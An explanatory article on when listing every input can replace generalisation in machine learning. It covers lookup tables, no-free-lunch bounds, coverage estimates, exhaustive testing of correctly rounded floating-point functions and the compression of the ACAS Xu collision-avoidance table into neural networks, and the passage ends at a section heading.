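# When listing every input can replace generalisation in machine learning

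## What it takes to list every input

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns to answer questions from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, its most common form, each example pairs an input with a label, which is the correct answer for that input. For instance, an email may be labelled "spam", or a photograph may be labelled with the name of the animal in it. After training, the program has to label inputs that were not among its examples. Doing so correctly is called generalisation, and much of the field's theory concerns when and why it is possible.

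A task doesn't need generalisation if people can write down every possible input with its label, because a stored list then gives the right answer every time. Wolpert draws the same boundary in *A Mathematical Theory of Generalization*. A system that its makers specify completely, in the form "given a, respond with b", is a database, and generalisation starts with an input that the learning set does not contain. He thought that nobody could list all the behaviour that makes up human intelligence, so a machine that fully mimicked people would have to extrapolate from a part of it. For a great many other tasks, it is less clear whether every input can be listed, but fairly simple arithmetic answers the question for many of them.

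### A table of a hundred sums

The addition table that children learn has the digits 0 to 9 down the side and again along the top. Its input space, the set of all inputs that a user could give the system, consists of 100 pairs of digits. The label of the pair (7, 8) is its sum, 15. Writing out all 100 pairs with their sums enumerates the input space. The result is a lookup table, which returns the recorded label for an input and computes nothing else.

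If the cell for 7 + 8 is erased from an addition table, the table returns nothing for that pair, while a child who knows how to carry still gets 15. With the cell in place, the table and the child give the same answers to all single-digit sums, so questions about those sums can't distinguish them. The table's answers come from memorisation, which means that each is right because that input and its label were stored during training. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a definition that works for any learning program. It takes the program's chance of answering an example correctly after training with that example, and subtracts its chance after training without it. If the difference is large (Feldman suggests more than about 0.5), the program has memorised the label. The difference is 1 for every cell of the addition table and 0 for a program that really adds.

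Memorising the examples is easy but usually of little use, because the exact examples are very unlikely to appear again, as Domingos explains in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*. He gives the example of a spam filter that records whether each of 100,000 dictionary words appears in an email. It has 2^100,000 possible inputs, a number with about 30,000 digits. Memorising works for the addition table because its examples recur constantly and no other inputs ever appear.

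### Five conditions

A table can take the place of a learner when all of these hold:

1. The inputs are finite in number and few enough to list.
2. Something can supply the correct label for each of them.
3. The labels stay true for as long as the table is in use.
4. The inputs met in use are the ones on the list.
5. The table fits into the available storage, and a search of it finishes in time.

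Single-digit addition meets the requirements so easily that a reader can overlook how demanding they are. The source of the labels, called an oracle, may be a formula, a game engine, a laboratory experiment or a person, and the time or money needed for one label is multiplied by the number of inputs. A complete table of a shop's prices can be wrong within days because prices change. A table stored on a slow disk may return the right answer too late.

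The requirement that the list match the inputs people actually send is probably the easiest to get wrong, because even a perfect list can fail it. Suppose someone using the addition table writes the two digits by hand and sends a photograph. The inputs are now photographs, and the 100 sums are useless until another program reads the digits. That program has to generalise, because people write the same digit in different ways.

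### Counting the inputs

Whether every input can be listed depends on how many there are. If an input consists of n features that are each either 0 or 1, there are 2^n possible inputs, because each added feature doubles the number. A yes/no task assigns one of two labels to each input, so each input doubles the number of possible labellings, giving 2^(2^n) possible functions.

| Binary features n | Inputs, 2^n | Possible yes/no functions, 2^(2^n) |
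|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number of 315,653 digits |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | a number of about 1.3 billion digits |

A complete table of inputs doubles in size with each added bit, so engineers quickly reach the limit of what they can list. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) describes a way to turn a trained neural network into hardware by replacing each artificial neuron with its complete table of inputs and outputs. A neuron with 6 input bits needs 64 entries and one with 20 needs 1,048,576, but limiting neurons to 6 bits is impractical for complicated datasets. In *Boolformer* (2023), d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues trained a network to read the complete table of a yes/no function and write a short logical formula for it. Feeding in the whole table limited them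 to 10 input variables, or 1,024 rows.

A continuous quantity, such as a distance or a speed, has infinitely many possible values, so listing every input requires replacing them with a finite grid, a step called discretisation. With k values for each of d quantities, the grid has k^d points. Ten values for each of three quantities make 1,000 points, and ten values for each of ten quantities make 10 billion. Halving the spacing to improve accuracy multiplies the number of points by about 2^d. The grid still requires some generalisation, because a real input nearly always falls between grid points. Using the nearest entry, or blending several neighbours, gives a good answer only if the true answer changes little over that distance.

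A few more bits of input can make a feasible list impossible. A 32-bit number has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, and storing a yes/no answer for each takes half a gigabyte. Programmers do check mathematical functions on every one of these values, as the next section describes. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each pure black or pure white, is roughly enough to show one handwritten digit. It has 784 pixels and so 2^784 possible versions, about 10^236. By comparison, physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. The top row of the picture and four pixels of the second row account for 2^32 versions, and each of the remaining 752 pixels doubles the count.

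Nearly all of those pictures look like static, and no camera will ever produce them. Images of digits fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, which helps learning programs. Domingos calls this the "blessing of non-uniformity". Listing only the pictures that look like digits would first require a rule that separates them from static, and that rule is most of what the learner had to learn.

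### What an incomplete list buys

Suppose a task has N inputs, all equally common in use, and two possible labels, and suppose the labels have no pattern whatever, as if a coin toss had fixed each one. A table holds n of them. On the share n/N that it holds, it makes no errors. On the remaining share, 1 − n/N, nothing beats a guess, and a guess is wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore

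(n/N) × 0 + (1 − n/N) × 1/2 = (1 − n/N)/2.

For 10,000 inputs, this gives an error of 25% with half of the labels known, 5% with 9,000 known and 0.5% with 9,900 known. Each label removes the same amount of error because it helps only with its own input, so the error reaches zero only at n = N. In *Reformulation of the No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Entangled Data Sets*, Sharma, Cerezo and colleagues (2020) quote the general version for L possible labels, in which the error averaged over all functions and training sets is at least (1 − 1/L)(1 − n/N) for any learner. With L = 2, this is the formula above. If labels were assigned at random from the 19 possible sums of two digits, 0 to 18, a hundred-cell table with ten cells missing would have an error of about 9.5%.

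The bound is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example in which a learner predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: its temperature, colour and smell. There are 8 possible bowls and 256 ways to label them. Suppose the learner has tried six bowls and none was tasty. Four labelings of the last two bowls remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts for these two, it gets both right under one labeling, one right under two labelings, and both wrong under the fourth. Its average error on the untried bowls is therefore 1/2, whether it expects the pattern to continue or to reverse. More generally, the theorem shows that for any training set that leaves out at least one input, every learning algorithm has an expected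 error of 1/2 on the inputs left out, if all labelings get equal weight. The theorem doesn't apply to a complete table, because the table leaves no inputs out.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to weighting every labeling equally in that average, and the objection seems right. If all 256 labelings are equally likely, the six bowls already tried carry no information about the other two, so weighting them equally amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. The theorem does not show that real tasks are like that. It still supports a more modest claim, that no learner working from data alone can do well on every task. Each learner has to favour some labelings over others before the data arrive, and this preference is called its inductive bias.

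So any result better than (1 − n/N)/2 rests on an assumption about structure. In the addition table, if a learner assumes that the order of the two digits doesn't matter, 55 cells determine all 100. If it assumes that raising either digit by one raises the answer by one, a single cell is enough. Both assumptions are true of addition. But if the same grid held travel times between ten towns in hilly country, where going uphill takes longer than going down, a learner that assumed symmetry would give wrong answers with no sign of error. A lookup table avoids this problem because a missing cell is visibly empty.

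*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for how well a learning algorithm generalises. The formula uses two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every function that might be the true one. The first list describes the algorithm, and the second gives the real-world probability of each function given the training data. The lists are multiplied entry by entry, and the sum of the products determines how well the algorithm does. It does well to the extent that the two lists line up, which the data alone cannot guarantee.

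Domingos points out that a million examples of a yes/no function of 100 binary variables leave 2^100 − 10^6 labels unknown, and that without further information no method can predict them better than a coin flip. Even a trillion examples would cover only about 10^-18 of the inputs. Programs do learn such functions, because the ones people care about are far from random: similar inputs tend to have similar labels, or only a few of the variables matter, or a short rule covers everything. The program that d'Ascoli and colleagues trained gives a rough measure of the difference. It found exact formulas for comparing two numbers with up to 10 input variables in total, but for typical random functions it succeeded only with up to 4. A random function of ten variables almost never has a formula short enough for the program to write, and a simple counting argument shows that most such functions have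 no description much shorter than their own table of 1,024 entries.

### Random sampling is a slow way to list

People who assemble training data usually collect whatever turns up, which is closer to drawing inputs at random, with repeats allowed, than to listing them in order. Working out how long it takes to draw every input at least once is the coupon collector's problem, named after a shopper who wants one of each coupon.

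If all N inputs are equally likely and i of them are still missing, the next draw is new with probability i/N, so the average wait for a new one is N/i draws. Adding up the waits from i = N down to i = 1 gives the average number of draws needed to see every input, N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), which is close to N(ln N + 0.58), where ln is the natural logarithm. The addition table, with 100 cells, would take about 519 random draws on average, and 10,000 inputs would take about 98,000.

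Most of that effort goes into the end of the list. Collecting the first 9,900 of 10,000 inputs takes about 46,000 draws on average, and the last hundred take another 52,000, including 10,000 for the final one. *Analyzing Collection Strategies* (2026) cites a result of Erdős and Rényi that the total stays close to its average, so a much earlier finish is unlikely. After N ln N + xN draws, the probability of having all N inputs approaches e^(−e^(−x)) as N grows. For 10,000 inputs, 95% confidence in a complete list takes around 122,000 draws. A collector who doesn't know N cannot tell when the list is complete.

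*New results on a generalized coupon collector problem using Markov chains* (2014) shows that the expected time to collect every input by random draws is shortest when all inputs are equally likely. *The logarithmic Zipf version of the coupon collector's problem* (2015) cites a stronger result, that equal probabilities also give the lowest chance of still missing an input after any given number of draws. Real inputs are rarely equally likely. In many collections of text and images, the frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i. (The section on photographs returns to Feldman's account of why learners memorise, which starts from such long-tailed data.) With 10,000 inputs under Zipf's law, the rarest has a probability of about 1 in 98,000. Drawing that one input takes as many draws on average as collecting all 10,000 would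 if they were equally likely.

### The chance that the next input is new

A table that leaves out some inputs may still be good enough if those inputs don't come up in use. This depends on the table's coverage, the share of incoming inputs that it already holds. The complement of coverage is the missing mass, the total probability of all inputs that have not appeared so far. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains it with an urn of coloured balls, where the missing mass is the probability that, after some draws, the next ball has a colour not yet seen.

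The chance that the next draw will be an input not yet seen can be estimated from the draws already made. The estimate is the number of inputs that have turned up exactly once, divided by the number of draws. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), it came out of I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose a help desk logs 1,000 entries containing 700 different questions. Of these, 550 came up once, 90 came up twice, and the other 60 account for 270 entries. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 550/1,000, or 55%. By this estimate, a table with perfect answers to all 700 questions would fail on more than half of future questions. The naive estimate assigns all the probability to questions in the log, so it would put the failure rate at zero.

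The method works because each log entry can be tested for novelty against the other 999. An entry would have been new to someone who had only those 999 exactly when it occurs once in the full log. Of the 1,000 entries, 550 pass this test. Strictly, the average describes a log of 999 entries, which makes the method slightly biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n draws. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the worst-case average of the squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For the help desk, this means a typical error of at most about 2.5 percentage points.

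That precision is fine when the answer is 55% but much less adequate when it is near zero, where someone hoping to replace a learner with a table would want it to be. If every question in the log had come up at least twice, the estimate would be 0, but the true missing mass could easily be 0.1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about how the probabilities are spread, no estimator can keep its error small relative to the missing mass.

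The estimate also depends on where the draws come from. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of AI systems that search for new knowledge, applies Good–Turing to a generating program's output and limits the result to that program in its current state. The help desk's 55% likewise holds only for the kind of customer who wrote in during the logging period, and a new product would immediately invalidate it. *NOVA* also notes that the unseen outputs include invalid ones, so the figure is an upper bound for the valid ones. Misspelt questions would raise the help desk's estimate in the same way.

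### Correct on every input

Coverage and missing mass are both averages over the inputs that occur, and for some tasks an average isn't enough. For these tasks, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, propose a harder standard called exact learning, a notion they take from Dana Angluin's work of the 1980s. Statistical learning, the usual approach, aims at a low average error on inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, while exact learning aims at a correct answer on every possible input. They focus on deductive reasoning, where the rules determine the right answer and one wrong step spoils the conclusion. They prove that exact learning takes far more than a training source that gives every input some probability, however small.

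In the first example, the inputs are strings of d binary digits, all equally likely. The target function either returns 0 for every string or returns 1 for the all-zeros string and 0 for everything else. Until the all-zeros string appears in training, both functions produce identical data, so any learner that is right about one is wrong about the other. With d = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and a sample of 100,000 misses the all-zeros string about 91% of the time. Reliably identifying the function takes on the order of 2^d examples, about as many as there are inputs. Yet the average error is tiny even without identifying it, since a program that always returns 0 is wrong on at most one string in a million. For d = 100, a suitable learner gets its average error below 1% with on the order of d² examples (some multiple of 10,000), while identifying the function exactly would take about 10^30.

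György and colleagues have a second example, which avoids the possible objection that the first is rigged because one of its two labels hardly ever appears. Each half of the input string is read as a number. One function returns yes if the left number is greater than the right, and the other if it is greater or equal. Both return yes about half the time and follow a very simple rule, but they differ only on ties, which have probability 2^(−d/2). For two 32-bit numbers, a tie occurs about once in 4.3 billion random pairs.

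The general theorem behind both examples has a short proof. Let p be the probability that a random input falls where two candidate functions disagree. A sample of fewer than 1/(2p) inputs misses that region at least half the time. The learner then cannot tell which function is correct, so for at least one of them its overall probability of failure is at least 1/4.

The theorem applies to a learner that must allow for both functions. A program built to return "greater or equal" whatever the data would be exactly right from the start if that were the target. This again is the no-free-lunch point that prior assumptions can replace examples. But a standard multilayer network trained by the usual methods is designed to have no built-in bias towards either label or any input position. György and colleagues show that this symmetry is enough to make the bound apply to such a network on the comparison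 task.

Choosing the examples carefully can greatly reduce how many are needed. For one common type of linear classifier, which keeps its dividing line as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are provably enough to teach the target exactly. For two 32-bit numbers (d = 64), that is 130 examples instead of billions. But whoever chooses them must already know the function and must fit the choice to the learner.

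How much this matters depends on how much harm a single error can do. A spam filter that is wrong on one email in a million needs no improvement. György and colleagues concede that ordinary training may eventually remove the visible mistakes for most practical purposes, but they argue that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable where it could lead to catastrophe. They also accept that nobody can expect a system to be right on every new input where data alone define the right answer, as in image or speech recognition.

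Even when a learner has become exact, its makers still have to verify that it is. To confirm that a network compares two m-bit numbers correctly, they might have to run it on all 2^(2m) pairs. A machine that checks a billion pairs a second could test all 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers in about four seconds, but it would need 585 years for 32-bit numbers.

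## Mathematical functions checked on every 32-bit number

Programs in science, graphics and machine learning constantly call mathematical library functions such as the exponential, the logarithm and the sine. Among useful tasks, computing a function of a single 32-bit number is about the best candidate for complete enumeration. A program can list all 2^32 inputs, their labels never go out of date, and the function accepts no other inputs.

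### Why the last digit is sometimes wrong

A 32-bit floating-point number is a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent E and 23 bits give a fraction F. For ordinary values, the number is ±(1 + F/2^23) × 2^(E−127). Other bit patterns stand for infinity, numbers very close to zero and invalid results. The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger in size. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.00000012, and just above 16,777,216 it is 2, so the format cannot represent 16,777,217.

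The exact value of a logarithm or a sine nearly always falls between two adjacent numbers in the format. The correctly rounded result is the exact value rounded once, usually to the nearest number in the format. A library can only approximate the exact value, and a tiny error can change the result if that value lies almost halfway between the two numbers. Suppose a calculator keeps four digits and the exact answer is 1.23450001. The correct result is 1.235, but an approximation of 1.23449999 rounds to 1.234. The same error would not change the result if the exact answer were 1.2342. Nobody can say in advance how many digits a library must calculate to round a given input's result correctly, which specialists call the table maker's dilemma.

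A wrong last digit rarely does harm in itself, but different libraries produce it on different inputs, so the same program can give different results on two machines. Correct rounding removes that problem. IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division but only recommends it for functions such as the sine.

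In *RLIBM-32*, Lim and Nagarakatte (2021) ran ten functions from several libraries on every 32-bit input and counted the errors. The table gives their counts for six of the functions. For the last column, the program converted each input to 64 bits, called the 64-bit function and rounded its answer back to 32 bits. In that column, the counts are the same for the GNU library (glibc) and Intel's library.

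| Function | GNU library, 32-bit | Intel library, 32-bit | Either library, 64-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x | 420,000 | 1,060 | 5 |
| log10 x | 30 million | 150,000 | 1 |
| e^x | 170,000 | 250,000 | 0 |
| 2^x | 170,000 | 720,000 | 2 |
| sinh x | 71 million | 250,000 | 2 |
| cosh x | 18 million | 140,000 | 0 |

The largest count in the table is 1.7% of all inputs. The small counts are a better argument for checking every input, because a test on a million random inputs would have about a 0.1% chance of hitting any of the five wrong logarithms. CR-LIBM, a library designed to round every 64-bit result correctly, also gets five logarithms wrong when its results are rounded again to 32 bits, because rounding twice can differ from rounding once. For example, 0.1349999 rounds to 0.13 at two decimals, but rounding it to three decimals first gives 0.135, which then rounds to 0.14.

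### From a list of answers to a polynomial

RLIBM, a project at Rutgers University, derives a formula from the complete list of correct answers. The answers come from MPFR, a slow library that calculates to as many digits as its user asks for. Lim and Nagarakatte ran it with up to 400 bits of precision and rounded each result to 32 bits, which gave them a label for every input.

The formula runs in 64-bit arithmetic, where typically about half a billion values round to the same 32-bit result. These values form an interval, and RLIBM lets the formula return any of them. Designers usually aim for the exact value instead, with one error limit for all inputs, which must be strict enough for the most difficult input. RLIBM's interval is as wide as the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, no matter where the exact value lies within it. This extra room is why a shorter polynomial is often enough.

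Polynomials fit well only over a short range, so the inputs have to be squeezed into one. For sin(πx), simple rules deal with very small, very large and invalid inputs, which leaves about 800 million. The sine repeats and is symmetric, so these fold into the range from 0 to 0.5, where 184 million distinct values remain. The method then writes each value as N/512 + R, where N is a whole number from 0 to 255 and R is at most 1/512, and applies a school identity:

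sin(π(N/512 + R)) = sin(πN/512) × cos(πR) + cos(πN/512) × sin(πR)

Two small tables hold the 512 sines and cosines that depend on N. The program must still find one polynomial for sin(πR) and another for cos(πR), over about 110 million values of R. For each original input, it calculates how far off the polynomials can be before the final answer leaves its interval. When several inputs share the same R, it keeps the overlap of their limits.

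Each R now gives a condition on the coefficients c₀ to c_d of a polynomial of degree d:

l ≤ c₀ + c₁R + c₂R² + … + c_dR^d ≤ h

R is a known number here, so the condition is linear in the coefficients, and linear programming is a standard method for satisfying many such conditions at once. But the available solvers can handle only a few thousand conditions, far fewer than the 110 million here. Lim and Nagarakatte therefore give the solver a sample of the inputs, plus those with the least room for error. The program rounds the solver's coefficients to 64 bits. If the rounding pushes a sampled answer out of its interval, the program narrows that interval slightly and solves again. Once all the sampled answers fit, it evaluates the polynomial at every R on the list. Any R where the polynomial misses its interval is a counterexample. The program adds the counterexamples to the sample and repeats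 the cycle until it finds none. If the sample exceeds 50,000 or the solver finds no solution, the program splits the range and fits a separate polynomial to each part.

For sin(πx), two three-term polynomials satisfy every condition without a split. They were fitted to a small sample of inputs and generalise perfectly to the rest. The program confirms this by checking every input, so there is no need to estimate generalisation from held-out inputs. A few inputs with tight limits largely determine the coefficients, much like the carefully chosen examples in György and colleagues' account of exact learning.

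Each of the ten functions took between 19 minutes and about seven hours to generate. Labelling the list, which meant running the oracle and computing the intervals, took 86% of the total time, far more than fitting the formula.

RLIBM-32's functions give correct results on all 2^32 inputs and are usually faster than those in other libraries. In Lim and Nagarakatte's own measurements on one Intel machine, they ran on average 1.1 times as fast as the GNU library's 32-bit versions, 1.5 times as fast as Intel's and twice as fast as CR-LIBM's. The GNU library was faster on the three logarithms, where it also makes many errors. Intel's compiler can produce code that processes several inputs at once, and RLIBM-32 was about 10% slower than that code.

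### Four kilobytes instead of 17 gigabytes

A stored table of sin(πx) would need four bytes for each of 2^32 inputs, or 17 gigabytes. The formula needs 512 sines and cosines and six coefficients, which take about 4 kilobytes, so it is in effect an exact compression of the table. The developers need the complete list to build and certify the formula, but can discard it afterwards.

According to *RLIBM-PROG* (Aanjaneya, Lim and Nagarakatte, 2021), mainstream libraries had not adopted the earlier RLIBM functions because functions split into many polynomials need large tables of coefficients, and these libraries must also run on microcontrollers. The paper introduces a better way to choose the sample. For a polynomial with k terms, the program draws 6k² conditions from the full list, or 216 for six terms, and solves them. It then checks the solution against the full list. If the solution violates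 few enough conditions, the program doubles the weight of each violated one so that later draws are more likely to include it. The resulting polynomials need about a tenth of the storage of the earlier ones, and LLVM, a widely used compiler project, has adopted three of the logarithm functions.

A single polynomial can also work for several number formats. *RLIBM-ALL* (Lim and Nagarakatte, 2021) produces a 34-bit result, and rounds any value that does not fit exactly to the neighbour whose last bit is 1. The two extra bits then show which side of a halfway point the exact value was on, so rounding again to a shorter format cannot cause the error seen with 0.1349999. The same polynomial gives correct results for formats from 10 to 32 bits and for all five of the standard's rounding rules, such as always rounding up. *RLibm-MultiRound* (Park, Kim and Nagarakatte, 2025) removed the need to switch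 the processor's rounding rule before and after each call, and more than doubled the speed.

Chip makers now use exhaustive checks as well. In *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications*, Anderson, Cornea and colleagues (2026) describe 19 functions for Intel processors that handle 16 numbers at a time, and they validated the single-input functions on every 32-bit input. The new functions have 4.65 times the throughput of Intel's correctly rounded functions that take one number at a time, but only 42% of the speed of Intel's vector functions that allow an error of about one unit in the last place.

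### The limit at 64 bits

At a million checks a second, a program can test all 2^32 inputs in about 72 minutes, but 2^64 inputs would take about 585,000 years. This rules out testing every input one by one in double precision, the 64-bit format that most scientific programs use.

A common approach in double precision was the one Abraham Ziv proposed in 1991. The program calculates an approximation and a bound on its error. If everything within the bound rounds to the same number, that number is correct. Otherwise, the program tries again with more digits. Most inputs need only one attempt, but a few can take far longer. *Le projet CORE-MATH* (2022) quotes a comparison in which the slowest exponential in IBM's MathLib, which uses this method, took 6,500 times as long as the average one. The ratio for the CR-LIBM library was 6.6.

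CR-LIBM did so much better because its developers knew the hardest-to-round inputs, whose exact results come closest to a rounding boundary. Enough precision to round these inputs correctly is enough for every other input. *A problem left unsolved by Jean-Michel* (Zimmermann, 2025) gives an input near 0.498 whose sine begins with 53 significant bits followed by 66 1s. A program that has to round down needs about 119 bits to distinguish this value from the double-precision number just above it.

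Finding such inputs took decades. Lefèvre and Muller reported a four-year search covering the major functions, in some cases only over part of their range. The faster search methods skip most inputs. A function is nearly a straight line over a short stretch, so a little number theory can rule out the whole stretch at once. This fails for the sine of a huge number. Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 2^1023 are 2^971 apart, and the sine jumps from 0.563 to −0.976 between one and the next. In 2025 the overview *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* still listed the hardest cases of sine and cosine as known only below 2,048.

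In November 2025 Zimmermann announced that he and Tue Ly of Google had closed this gap by brute force. For the largest inputs, their program takes every 15,106,909,301st number instead of consecutive numbers. A step of that size is almost exactly a whole number of turns around the circle, so the sine barely changes from one number to the next. A cubic polynomial can then approximate it, and each new value takes three additions. The search took about 2.4 processor cycles per value, where MPFR would need around 10,000. In *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann put the full search for the sine at less than two weeks on 16 machines with 256 cores each.

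Lefèvre and colleagues conclude that "an exhaustive check is now doable for double precision". Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Ziv*, call exhaustive testing infeasible for formats of 64 bits or more. Both claims seem to be right, because they refer to different checks. The search by Lefèvre and colleagues covers the inputs of the mathematical sine and looks for exact values near a rounding boundary, without running any library's code. Showing that a library is correct still requires a proof that its error stays small enough, backed up by tests on the hard inputs that the search found.

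Random tests are unlikely to include those inputs. Lee and colleagues tested three new functions on a billion random inputs each and found every result correctly rounded. If the bits of a result were random, 43 identical bits in a row would occur at the critical place about once in 4.4 trillion inputs. At that rate, there would be 1,024 such cases between one power of two and the next, and Lefèvre and colleagues found an average of 1,034 for the sine. A billion random inputs therefore have only about a 0.02% chance of including one.

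An exhaustive search can still miss cases if the program is wrong or misused. Toru Koizumi found three hard cases of the sine missing from an earlier list. They had been missed because Zimmermann had used the search software incorrectly. A new search also found a missing case of the tangent.

The lists belong to CORE-MATH, an open-source project led from the French institute Inria. By 2025 it offered correctly rounded 32-bit and 64-bit versions of all but two of the functions in the current C standard. Zimmermann tested the sine, cosine and tangent functions of CORE-MATH and LLVM on the new hard cases and reported no failures. In their survey *Correctly-rounded evaluation of a function*, Brisebarre, Hanrot, Muller and Zimmermann argue that IEEE 754 should require correct rounding for a core set of functions. The revision due in 2029 may do so.

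Checking every input is still infeasible for functions of two double-precision numbers. Going through all 2^128 pairs at the speed of the sine search would take more than 10^18 years. *Towards a correctly-rounded and fast power function in binary64 arithmetic* presents algorithms for x^y with formally verified proofs, but the algorithms are guaranteed to round correctly only if the hardest cases are known.

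## An aircraft collision-avoidance table and its replacement by a neural network

Unlike 32-bit numbers, the distance, angle and speed of an approaching aircraft are continuous, so engineers can list encounters only on a grid. They have done this for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. About once a second, ACAS Xu looks up the current encounter in a stored table to get an instruction, such as a left turn. The table is too large for the computers on many aircraft, so researchers have tried to replace it with neural networks or exact compressed copies. Because the complete table exists, they can check any replacement on every entry.

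### Seven variables and five advisories

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, use seven variables to describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system, called the ownship, and another aircraft, called the intruder:

1. the distance between them
2. the direction to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
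3. the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading
4. the ownship's speed
5. the intruder's speed
6. the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
7. the previous advisory

The table covers horizontal manoeuvres and has five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no manoeuvre. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The previous advisory is one of the inputs because an aircraft that has started turning left should rarely switch to the right.

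For every grid point, the table holds five scores, one for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the best score.

### How dynamic programming fills in the scores

The oracle for this table is a calculation. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, give the equation that the scores in such a model satisfy:

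Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of action a in state s. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is negative for anything undesirable. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all next states, using the score of the best action in each. The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Since the scores appear on both sides of the equation, the computer starts with rough values and repeatedly recalculates every score from the current ones until they settle. This is a form of dynamic programming called value iteration.

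In a simplified example that leaves out γ, a near-collision scores −1,000 and an order to turn scores −1. In one state, flying straight on has a 1% chance of leading to a near-collision in the next second, and turning reduces this to 0.05%. Flying on scores −10, and turning scores −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the best advisory is to turn. In the next round, the computer uses −1.5 as the value of this state when it scores the states that lead to it. Over many rounds, the risk of a collision comes to affect the scores of encounters that are still many seconds away from one.

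The resulting labels are correct only relative to the model and its rewards, and can change. Julian and colleagues found that the table often gave "split" alerts, in which the system announces that the conflict is over and then orders another turn. Revising the scores to reduce these alerts made the earlier table out of date, even though the way aircraft fly had not changed.

### About 90 million states in each of five tables

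Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the size of the grid. It has 10 values for the time to the loss of vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds:

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840

The system has one table of this size for each of the five previous advisories, which makes about 449 million states in all. Each table is 944 megabytes, so together they take up 4.7 gigabytes.

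Julian and colleagues, however, count 120 million points for all seven variables, including the previous advisory. The two papers therefore describe different versions of the table, and the 2026 version has about 3.7 times as many points. The 2018 version has nine values for the vertical time instead of ten, which explains only a small part of the difference, so the grid must also have become finer in other variables. Boniol and colleagues take their grid from the December 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu.

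### Between the grid points

For an encounter between grid points, ACAS Xu uses the scores of the nearest one, a small generalisation that any grid requires. The rounding isn't always negligible. If the 39 directions to the intruder are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 9.5 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the assumed position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by as much as 830 feet sideways. Studies of these systems usually count a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet, at the same altitude, as a near mid-air collision. Halving the spacing in all six gridded variables would make each table about 64 times as large.

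Sensors also introduce error, so ACAS Xu considers several possible positions and speeds around the measured ones and weights each by its likelihood. It looks up each advisory's scores for all of these possibilities, computes their weighted sum, and issues the advisory with the best total. The system also combines scores when several intruders are nearby. A replacement that stores only the best-scoring advisory at each grid point can't do either calculation.

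### Compression to a thousandth of the size

Dynamic programming originally produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores for ACAS Xu. The system's developers reduced this by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly, but the table still took over 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues estimated that a version for existing hardware should stay below about 120 megabytes.

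The researchers first tried a linear formula and decision trees. The formula was about as inaccurate as giving every entry the average score. The trees, which sort the encounters by a series of threshold tests, gave the wrong advisory at more than 6% of the grid points when limited to 100 megabytes. A neural network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 adjustable numbers needed only 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size, and gave the wrong advisory at 2.02% of the points. This test used no held-out inputs, because the network had trained on the whole table.

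The result depended on how the training penalised errors. The usual penalty, or loss, is the square of the difference between the network's score and the table's. But the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores. If the table scores them −10.0 and −10.2 and the network outputs −10.15 and −10.05, both errors are small, but the network chooses the wrong advisory. Julian and colleagues used an asymmetric loss, which adds an extra penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. The remaining errors then tend to widen the gap between the best advisory and the others. With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% with the usual loss.

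The large network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the nine vertical times and five previous advisories. Each has about 11,000 adjustable numbers, and only one runs at a time. This array was 3% faster than the table.

### Better than the table in simulation

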